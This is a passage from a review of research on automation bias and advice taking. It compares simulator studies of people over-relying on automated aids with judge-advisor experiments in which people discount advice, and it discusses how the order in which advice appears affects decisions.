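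The other two scenarios gave similar averages. In one, 69 students imagined driving home while the car's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and the average was −0.01. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor while the two sources disagreed about whether its core was overheating, and the average was 0.04, with a wider margin of error.

Participants in these two studies also preferred certain actions regardless of whether the computer or the gauges called for them. When the two sources disagreed about whether action was needed, the reactor students leaned towards the computer if it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges if they indicated one (−0.38). The preference for a shutdown was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity. The drivers preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, but not where stopping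 was dangerous.

Some commission errors in the flight simulation may have the same cause. The monitor's wrong recommendations always called for an action, while the gauges generally called for a different action or none. A student unsure which to believe may have pressed the button because doing something felt safer than doing nothing. But this can't explain the omission errors, in which students failed to act.

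Skitka concludes that students in the flight simulation made commission errors because they did not consult the gauges. If that is right, they followed the computer because its message reached them first and without effort, not because they generally believed computers over gauges. Commission and omission errors would then have the same cause, a failure to check.

### What hypothetical choices leave out

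The conclusion depends on an argument by elimination. Students did not discount the gauges in the scenarios, so they probably did not discount them in the simulator either, which leaves failing to look as the explanation. This argument works only if people weigh evidence the same way in both settings, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

The students in the simulator had to keep up the joystick task through eight trials of more than eight minutes each, while those given scenarios had nothing else to do. A person under that load might notice that a gauge contradicts the monitor and still go with the monitor because resolving the conflict takes time. The scenarios also showed two percentages side by side, which made choosing the higher one an obvious rule. People who work with real equipment rarely have either number.

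Questionnaires can also miss automation bias, because what people say they would do can differ sharply from what they do. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

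Skitka took the aeroplane scenario from a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the pilots complied, whereas 25 per cent made the same error with a traditional checklist. Students given the scenario on paper showed no such preference for the computer.

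That contrast is consistent with a failure to look, because the pilots had to find the contradicting evidence, while the students had just read it. It is equally consistent with people seeing the evidence but discounting it under pressure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what people looked at before they followed the aid.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) obtained such a record in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They asked engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid offered a diagnosis, and the student could accept it or choose another repair. The readings needed to test the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings each fault required,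 so they could tell from the clicks whether a student had checked enough to expose a wrong diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid. All had trained for hours, and the experimenters had warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then gave one wrong diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

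Only seven of those 18 students had skipped any of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, saw evidence against the diagnosis and accepted the diagnosis anyway. The simplest version of the checking explanation, in which people err because they don't look at the evidence, doesn't account for those 11.

The time spent on each reading suggests that the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis missed the contradiction rather than discounted it. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something did not fit. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual, but they should have slowed down too if they had noticed the contradiction and overruled it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students kept up the routine of checking but no longer paid attention to what the readings showed.

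In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers tested this idea by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed.
- One had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

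Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had presented the same experiment at a conference in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Eleven errors are too few to estimate how common each cause is, and the four middle cases are open to another interpretation. Three of those students reported that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, when it was much lower. They may not have registered the number, or they may have interpreted or remembered it in light of the diagnosis. Either way, they did not knowingly set the evidence aside. Manzey and colleagues think such well-trained people were unlikely to see what they expected when the readings were so clear, but questions asked after the decision cannot rule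 this out.

People can obey an instruction to check a gauge without thinking about what it shows. This would also explain a puzzling result from Skitka's experiment comparing single students with crews of two. Students told in training that they must verify the monitor's recommendations followed 3.31 of six wrong ones on average, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 among students told only that they could verify them.

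Seeing the aid fail worked better. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, nine of the 44 students who had not yet seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis. Only two of the 44 who had seen it fail once, at the start of the session, did so. The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given in between, five or 20, made no detectable difference.

The early failure also affected trust and checking differently. In the groups that worked with the aid for longest, students who had seen it fail trusted it much less at first, and their trust slowly recovered as it went on being right. Their checking did not decline in the way their recovering trust would have suggested. Over the whole session, they opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among students who had not seen a failure.

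Effort also affected what students checked. As the first experiment went on, they sensibly saved effort by opening fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 94 per cent of the essential ones. But the hardest faults required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect. This test took the most effort, and students with the most automated version of the aid tended to omit it.

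### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias (not consulting the contrary evidence) from strong automation bias (following the aid despite that evidence), which divides these causes into two groups. They link the weak form to the theory that people use aids to save mental effort, and the strong form to the theory that people trust machines more than the machines' performance warrants.

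Their main example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by David Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated computer system. When the system gave wrong advice on simple cases, commission errors rose by 65.8 per cent compared with prescribing without advice. The researchers attributed this partly to students opening less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

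Jovchevski and colleagues examine the strong form in the pathologists who estimated tumour cells. In 67 of their 560 estimates with AI assistance, the pathologists replaced their own earlier answer with the AI system's conflicting one. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

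Their other example is a game that Artur Klingbeil and colleagues described in 2024. Players saw another player's record and judged whether that person would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated when they received no advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had seen the contrary evidence and drawn their own conclusion from it, so a failure to look cannot explain the change.

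Jovchevski and colleagues count bias as strong only if the person at least registers the evidence. Four of the five students in the second experiment who had checked everything apparently did not, so they belong with the weak form. Judged by their clicks alone, they would count as strong cases, because they opened the evidence and followed the aid. Under the definition, only one of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis clearly showed strong bias. Any experiment that infers attention from clicks or eye movements is therefore likely to overstate how common strong bias is.

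Most of the bias that human factors researchers have observed in simulators is thus weak bias, which has no close equivalent in the other research traditions. In the standard advice experiment, the judge has no gauge to consult and cannot overlook the advice because it appears on the screen. Participants in Asch's experiments could plainly see the lines they were asked to compare.

Strong bias is much closer to what the other traditions study. A person who has an answer or clear evidence of their own gives way to a conflicting answer, as a judge does when adopting an advisor's estimate or a participant does when repeating the group's wrong answer. The experiments that provide evidence for strong bias are also built like advice studies, since the pathologists and the players in the game all formed their own judgement before they saw the AI's. Researchers can measure strong bias of this kind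 by how far a person moves from a first answer, but that measure cannot detect a person who never looked at the evidence.

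## Weighing advice against one's own opinion

Since the 1990s, advice researchers have reported that people who have already formed an answer usually move only part of the way towards someone else's, even when the other answer deserves more weight. The researchers usually report this as an average, which can include many cases in which people drop their own answer altogether, so the finding may be less opposed to automation bias than it looks.

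### A typical experiment

In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) asked students to estimate airline distances between European capitals. The students gave a first estimate, saw an earlier participant's estimate and gave a final one, rating their confidence both times. They did this for 20 distances, after ten practice rounds without advice. A control group also answered every question twice but saw no advice, so the researchers could separate the effect of advice from the effect of practice.

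The advice was useful, since in the practice rounds the students missed the true distance by 64 per cent on average and the advisors by 43 per cent. But the advisors were more accurate in only 56 per cent of cases. Their advantage came mostly from avoiding very large errors. The worst advisor was off by 146 per cent on average, and the worst student by 458 per cent.

Advice also improved the students' first answers to later questions, particularly when it was accurate. The weight of advice does not capture this influence because it is calculated from a new first answer in every round. A student who has learned from an advisor that their own estimates run too high will start lower next time, and so may have less distance to move toward the advice.

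Two older papers set the pattern for this research. In one of them, *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a task, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice. Everyone took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. The participants may have been polite, but they may also have been sensible, since a novice's answer still deserves some weight if the novice errs for different reasons.

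Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called the tendency to favour one's own opinion "egocentric discounting". In their first study, 25 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events and moved their estimates 29 per cent of the way towards the advice. They also studied how advisors acquire a reputation, and argued that judges give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice, and so treat an average advisor much like a poor one.

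### How far people move on average

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95 per cent interval 0.37 to 0.42), higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that researchers had usually given.

That narrow interval describes only the mean. Bailey and colleagues estimate the variance of the weights at 0.012 within studies and 0.015 between them. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie between 0.07 and 0.71. The data sets include people estimating life expectancies, who moved 16 per cent of the way towards the advice in one study, and people considering a car purchase, who moved 71 per cent.

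The true average may be slightly lower than 0.39. Statistical checks suggest that some studies with low weights were never published. Researchers also commonly record a move away from the advice as zero, which can only raise the average.

Bailey and colleagues call 0.39 too low by comparing it with 0.5, the best weight when judge and advisor are equally accurate and err independently. This standard is fair when the advisor is another participant much like the judge, but experts deserve more weight. People gave a weight of 0.48 to advisors whose descriptions suggested high quality, 0.37 to those with neutral descriptions and 0.32 to those who sounded poor. Although 0.48 is close to 0.5, an advisor whose errors are typically half the size of the judge's deserves 0.8, so people may discount experts more severely than they discount their peers.

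The gap between 0.37 and 0.32 is less certain. It is statistically significant in Bailey and colleagues' regression, but they treat the two weights as equal in their discussion. They also conclude that people respond to how accurate an advisor seems and not to how accurate the advice is. The evidence that people don't respond to the advice's actual accuracy is thin, because they could code it for only 35 per cent of the results and left it out of their main model.

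### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

People often choose between their own answer and the advice instead of combining them. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick pointed out in 2009 that the individual weights usually form three clusters, with many at exactly 0, some at exactly 1, and the rest in between. The many zeros pull the average down, so an average weight of 0.3 doesn't mean that a person moves about a third of the way toward the advice each time.

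Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, turned this observation into a model with two stages. A judge first decides whether to keep the first answer, adopt the advice or compromise. Only a judge who compromises then has to settle on how far to move. The average weight follows from both stages:

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

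Very different behaviour can therefore produce the same average. Suppose the judge and advisor are equally accurate, their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20, and judges can't tell which answer is closer to the truth.

| Behaviour | Ignore | Compromise | Adopt | Average weight | Standard deviation of final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move 30 per cent of the way | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 15.2 |
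| Sometimes meet halfway | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 17.9 |
| Always choose one answer | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.30 | 20.0 |

Always meeting halfway gives the best possible result, 14.1. A judge who always moves 30 per cent of the way towards the advice comes close to this, so mild discounting does little harm. A judge who always chooses one answer or the other gains nothing from the advice, because neither answer is better on average. In this example, most of the loss that researchers would attribute to discounting comes from failing to compromise.

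Judges who choose between their own answer and the advisor's take the advisor's in 30 per cent of cases. When the advice is worse than the answer they gave up, this looks just like strong automation bias, even though the average weight they give to advice indicates that they discount it.

Choosing one answer instead of averaging can be sensible if one source is much better and the judge knows which. If the errors are independent, averaging the two answers gives an error variance of (J + A)/4, where J is the judge's error variance and A is the advisor's. Adopting the advice gives A, which is smaller only if J is more than three times A, so the advisor's typical error must be less than about 58 per cent of the judge's. Soll (2013), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, reports that people are often sceptical of averaging and prefer to "chase the expert", adopting the opinion of whoever seems to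 know most.

A newer paper, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied the two-stage approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised between their own opinion and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. This qualifies the view that people choose one or the other. But the studies differed widely, and in some of them people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

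"Compromise" here covers every weight between 0 and 1. Someone who starts at 150 and sees advice of 163 counts as compromising whether they finish at 151, close to their initial answer, or at 162, close to the advice. The prevalence of compromise therefore doesn't show that most judges balance the two answers, and Helmer and colleagues note that people also frequently choose one answer outright.

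### Why people discount advice

The best-known explanation for why people give advice less weight than their own opinion is that they know the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's. Someone estimating the distance from London to Rome may remember that the flight took two and a half hours, but they see only the advisor's number and not the reasons for it. If this explanation is right, giving the advice less weight would be reasonable.

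If people discounted advice mainly because they have access to their own reasons, they should discount it less once they lose that access. Soll and Mannes (2011) tested this in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* by removing the cues on which judges had based their first estimates. The judges discounted the advice as much as before.

In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped people's own answers with the advice they were given. In the first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw their earlier answers next to those of other participants and could revise their own. For Brazil, the researchers showed each person a false "earlier answer" and presented the real one as advice. Someone who had answered 65 years would read that they had answered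 76 years and that another participant had answered 65. Afterwards, 76 of the 99 people said they had not noticed the swap.

If people discount advice because they know their own reasons, those 76 should have favoured the supposed advice, which was the answer they had reasons for. They favoured the false answer instead, and three further experiments gave the same result. People may still invent reasons for whatever they take to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues consider this unlikely because time pressure, which should make inventing reasons harder, did not reduce discounting in the experiment that tested it. That evidence is weaker, since a reason can come to mind very quickly.

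People may also discount advice because they think they are better than the advisor. Soll and Mannes asked judges to rate themselves and the advisor. The judges overrated themselves, but this accounted for only part of the discounting. For example, a judge who believes that the advisor's error variance is 1.5 times their own should give the advice a weight of 0.4. If the judge gives it 0.3, overconfidence explains the drop from equal weighting (0.5) to 0.4, and something else explains the rest.

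Overconfidence seems to matter with AI advice too. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions gave those predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Distrust of the AI contributed less, so neglecting a machine's advice doesn't necessarily mean distrusting machines.

A third possible cause is anchoring, in which the first answer pulls the final one towards itself merely because it came first. Anchoring usually fades quickly, but Nigel Harvey and Clare Harries found that people still discounted advice after doing several other tasks in between. In the same research, judges combined forecasts from four advisors, and they gave one forecast extra weight if it was really their own earlier one or if the experimenters labelled it as theirs. Anchoring doesn't explain why judges would give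 more weight to a stranger's forecast when it was labelled as their own. Anchoring could still have contributed to the result of Trouche and colleagues, whose participants saw the false answer on the screen as their starting point.

In the surviving evidence, people favour an answer because they believe it is theirs. Judges in Soll and Mannes's experiment tended to average two other people's estimates when combining them. When they revised their own estimate after seeing someone else's, they often ignored the advice, although they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. They evidently knew how to average but often did not do so with their own estimates. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people favoured their own judgement less when they could not form an opinion before seeing others' estimates. That result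 fits every explanation, because someone without a prior answer has no reasons for one, no anchor and no sense of ownership.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that discounting protects people from advisors whose interests differ from their own. On this view, people are wary by default and relax when an advisor seems honest and competent or gives a good argument. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, found some support for this in a two-player online game, where advice had less influence when competitive incentives encouraged dishonesty. People become warier when they have reason to be, but it is much harder to show that the same wariness causes discounting when the advisor is an anonymous student with nothing to gain.

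### What raises and lowers the weight

Besides expertise, people look for signs of quality such as the advisor's confidence. *Trust is a two way street* adds another cue, whether the advisor trusts the person receiving the advice, which has no obvious connection to accuracy. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues found in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* that people discounted identical advice less when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

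People take more advice when a task is difficult and less when they feel knowledgeable. In Bailey and colleagues' data, when information about the advisor was neutral, people moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a wish for social harmony may contribute to this difference, but people may simply feel less sure of their answers to such questions. People's age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference to how much advice they took.

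People also give advice more weight when they have paid for it. This resembles the sunk cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover influence a decision. Price would be a reasonable sign of quality only if better advisors charged more.

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their first answer, but the relationship is more complicated. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) showed judges two, four or eight opinions at once, and the judges gave little weight to those far from their own. In Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis of a 2015 experiment on distances between capitals, judges tended to keep their first answer when the advice was close to it, and they also gave little weight to advice that was very far away. This pattern may reconcile the older findings with Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting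 game, where people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the gap was wider.

Ignoring advice can make a judge's answer much less accurate when the advice is far from their own opinion, but it matters little when the advice is close, because adopting it would barely change the answer. The formula for the best weight depends on how accurate the two sources are and does not include the distance between their answers. A judge who dismisses an answer because it is far from their own treats the disagreement as evidence against the advisor, but it is equally evidence against the judge unless they have some reason to think themselves more accurate.

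People can give advice less weight after repeated use, even if the advisor never fails. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI system whose advice was always appropriate, but they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the session went on, which the researchers attribute to the effort of repeatedly comparing it with their own judgement.

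In another condition, the AI gave no advice on some decisions, chosen at random. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the advice they did receive, while people who thought they knew little tended to accept less. The quality of the advice was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain either change.

### One weight for every case

The discussion so far has used a single best weight for a given judge and advisor. In many jobs that weight should change from case to case, because the person sometimes has information that the advisor lacks. A shop manager may know that a product will feature in a television programme next week, while the forecasting algorithm has only past sales and prices.

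Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and an algorithm's, with roughly the same weights every time, whether or not they hold valuable private information. They call this "naïve advice weighting". In an online experiment, participants who predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions showed this bias, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

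For example, an algorithm might predict sales of 100 for each of two products. The manager has no additional information about the ordinary product, and 100 is the best available forecast, but the manager's rough guess is 120. For the television product, the manager correctly expects an extra 40 sales and predicts 140.

| Rule | Ordinary product (best forecast 100) | Television product (best forecast 140) |
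|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.8 on the algorithm | 104 | 108 |
| Weight of 0.5 on the algorithm | 110 | 120 |
| Weight of 0.2 on the algorithm | 116 | 132 |
| Algorithm plus the effect of private information | 100 | 140 |

With any constant weight between 0 and 1, the manager follows the algorithm too little on the ordinary product and too much on the television product. Raising the weight improves the first forecast and worsens the second. An advice researcher could cite the first as discounting, while a human factors researcher could cite the second as overreliance, since the manager had better evidence and still moved towards the algorithm's forecast. Both errors come from giving the algorithm the same weight each time, and the manager's opinion of it need not have changed.

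The manager could even get the average weight exactly right and still do badly on both products. Simply making people trust algorithms more, or less, would therefore not solve the problem. In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. Prediction error fell by 25 per cent, because participants could better judge when they knew something the algorithm had missed. In a third experiment, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only when they had private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent.

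*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a related change, in which an organisation asks people how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm lacks, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, within a simplified model, that this makes predictions more accurate when people's judgements contain random error. In the example, the manager would answer "0" and "plus 40", and the rough guess of 120 would not enter the forecast.

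To weigh an algorithm's advice, people need to know what information they share with it as well as what it has missed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who combine private information imperfectly with an AI recommendation. In the model, the benefit of the AI depends on what it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also examines "correlation neglect", or treating overlapping information as if it were independent. If the manager and the algorithm both predict high sales because both have seen last month's figures, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

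In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

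## Whether advice comes before or after a person's own answer

Automation researchers mostly find that people rely on aids too much, while advice researchers find that people rely on advice too little. In simulator studies of automation, people usually see the aid's output before they have decided anything, whereas people in judge-advisor studies answer before they see the advice. If committing to an answer makes people resist advice, this difference in timing could explain much of the disagreement.

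### The camouflaged soldiers

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues obtained both results with one task. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and decided whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

In the original study, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed 226 slides, either alone or with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. When students saw the aid's verdict before answering, they erred on 27 per cent of the slides it got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues took this as a sign of misuse. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

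In other experiments, students answered before seeing the aid's verdict. They then chose whether their pay should depend on their own decisions or the aid's. Most chose their own (83 per cent in one study), although the aid was more accurate.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing. This is plausible, because students can skip searching the slide only if they see the verdict first. But the measure changed as well as the order. One set-up counted errors slide by slide, and the other asked students to make a single choice between two complete sets of answers.

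The same student could produce both results without changing their opinion of the aid. Suppose a student blindly accepts the aid's verdict on 14 per cent of slides and judges the rest alone, getting 15 per cent of those wrong. They will be wrong on 27 per cent of the slides that the aid gets wrong and 13 per cent of the others, as in the experiment. If asked to stake their pay on one source, they will presumably choose their own judgement, which they use for 86 per cent of the slides.

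This student may even rely on the aid too little. With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, the student would get about 14 per cent of all slides wrong, while the aid would get 10 per cent wrong. This assumes that the slides the aid got wrong were no harder for people than the rest. If they were harder, the students relied on the aid even less.

### Advice before the photograph

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers must change the order and keep the measure the same. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) did so in five studies, reported in *Pushing away from representative advice*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one in which 605 people guessed a stranger's age from a photograph and earned a bonus for coming within three years. Half saw advice before they saw the photograph. The others saw the photograph and guessed, then saw the advice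 and could revise their guess. The researchers presented the advice as another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group.

Seeing advice first does not always make people rely on it more. Fewer of the advice-first group's guesses fell near the median, and the group had less confidence in the median. In another of the studies, people who saw advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional cues. Rader and colleagues call this a "push-away" effect.

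In another experiment with 1,232 people, some of the advice was extreme, such as an age estimate of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. This time, the people who saw the advice first stayed too close to it. Those who answered first were more accurate, whether the advice was good or bad, and both groups did better than people who received no advice.

The advice-first group could have made both errors by starting from the number they saw and adjusting it by a few years to suit the photograph. If the man is 40 and the advice is 40, any adjustment makes the guess worse. If the advice is 60, someone who lowers it by eight years guesses 52, which is still 12 years too high. Someone who has already guessed 43 can see that 40 is close to their guess and 60 is far from it. People who answered first generally followed advice near their own guess and tended to ignore advice far from it.

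Psychologists call this habit anchoring and adjustment, and they disagree about whether people reach their answers this way. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor, and proposed discarding the current version of the theory. Rader and colleagues observed the push-away effect directly in people's guesses, so the effect doesn't depend on that explanation.

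Forming an opinion first is not always an advantage, however. In three studies by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, people used others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods, and those who could not form a prior opinion were more accurate than those who could. In the age experiments, seeing advice first only delayed people's own judgement, since they still formed a view from the photograph. Removing that judgement altogether helps when it would mostly interfere with using several good opinions.

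### Changing the order with AI advice

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI system's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before the output appeared.

When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the second group 65 per cent. That gap is small and, with so few radiologists, uncertain. A sharper comparison comes from the rule for displaying flags. The system showed a red triangle only when its confidence reached 60 per cent, so findings just below and just above that line were almost equally likely in the AI's estimation. The table gives the share that radiologists reported:

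| Order | AI confidence 55–59%, no flag | AI confidence 60–65%, flag |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and AI output together | 20% | 48% |
| Own diagnosis first | 25% | 40% |

The triangle evidently influenced both groups, and had more influence on the radiologists who saw it from the start. The difference came mostly from non-urgent findings. The groups accepted flags on critical findings almost equally often (67 and 65 per cent).

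Answering first made the radiologists less ready to agree with the AI but no better at judging when it was wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI output at once were right 96 per cent of the time when it was correct, compared with 94 per cent for those who answered first. When the AI was incorrect, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent, and overall they were 91 and 90 per cent. The AI alone was right 94 per cent of the time, so both groups would have done better on this measure by copying it.

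Radiologists and officials assessing prisoners in Catalonia mostly keep whichever answer came first, whether it was their own or the machine's. Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output changed only 5 per cent of the diagnoses that conflicted with it. The Catalan officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and they see its assessment before confirming or modifying it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that the officials disagree with the system 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The 5 and 3.2 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the Catalan figure includes cases in which the official would have reached the same conclusion unaided.

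Agudo and colleagues based an experiment on the Catalan procedure, asking 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness testimonies with help from a fictitious AI system. The system was right about the first two defendants but contradicted the testimonies about the third. This mistake reduced accuracy more when people saw the system's assessment before giving their own judgement. Everyone had read the testimonies by then, so an early recommendation can sway people even when they have already seen the evidence against it.

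The experiment tested order only on a wrong recommendation, which favours answering first. When the advice is mostly good, that advantage can disappear. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85 per cent. Those who made their own diagnosis first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's answer and 82 per cent afterwards. The difference between 85 and 82 per cent could be due to chance (the 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to 8 percentage points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who consulted the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

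In that trial, doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A chatbot that has read someone's answer may repeat part of it as advice, a complication that older decision aids did not have. Answering first can therefore change the advice as well as the person's response to it.

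Researchers can also vary whether people see an aid before or after the evidence, which is closer to automation research. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people consider four products for a friend. After a product description, participants saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, then the other source. They rated the product at each stage. The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews. The reviews had similar influence in either position and could overturn an impression left by the summary.

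People who see a summary early can therefore still change their minds if they go on to read the evidence. In the experiment, the reviews appeared on the screen regardless, but a shopper can stop after reading the summary. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

### Anchoring on the aid's answer

Many of these papers attribute the effect of early advice to anchoring. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and people who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. The number on the wheel carried no information about the answer, so any influence it had was a mistake.

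Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues on the grounds that an AI system's estimate usually carries information. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that an AI model predicted students' results with 85 per cent accuracy, and training examples seemed to confirm this. In the main task of one experiment, however, the model was right only about 60 per cent of the time. On the cases it got wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who did not. Collins argues that, to avoid doing worse, they would have had to ignore a source they had good reason to believe. The treatments that made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones.

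Anchoring is therefore a bias only if people stay closer to the advice than its apparent accuracy justifies. An experiment doesn't demonstrate this bias if it shows only that people moved towards a useful number.

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. To count cases of automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for a type of DNA test. By that standard, experts gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI estimate in 7 per cent of assessments.

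To measure anchoring, the researchers calculated how well the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate predicted the second-round answer. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. The researchers also calculated a score that runs from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its answer. They divided the distance between an expert's two estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the AI's. The score averaged 0.51.

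Rosbach and colleagues interpret these figures as moderate anchoring, but no comparison group assessed the images twice without AI. Experts who reassess an image after two weeks will often give a different number anyway. Suppose they ignored the AI completely, and their two readings and the AI's estimate were equally accurate, with unrelated errors. The second reading would then be as close, on average, to the AI's estimate as to the first reading. The score would average 0.5 and the two weights would be about equal, which is close to what the researchers found.

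The countdown result has the same weakness. Experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under time pressure, off by an average of 15.3 percentage points instead of 13.6. A less accurate first estimate predicts the second one less well, which could increase the measured weight of the AI's estimate even if nobody relied on the AI more.

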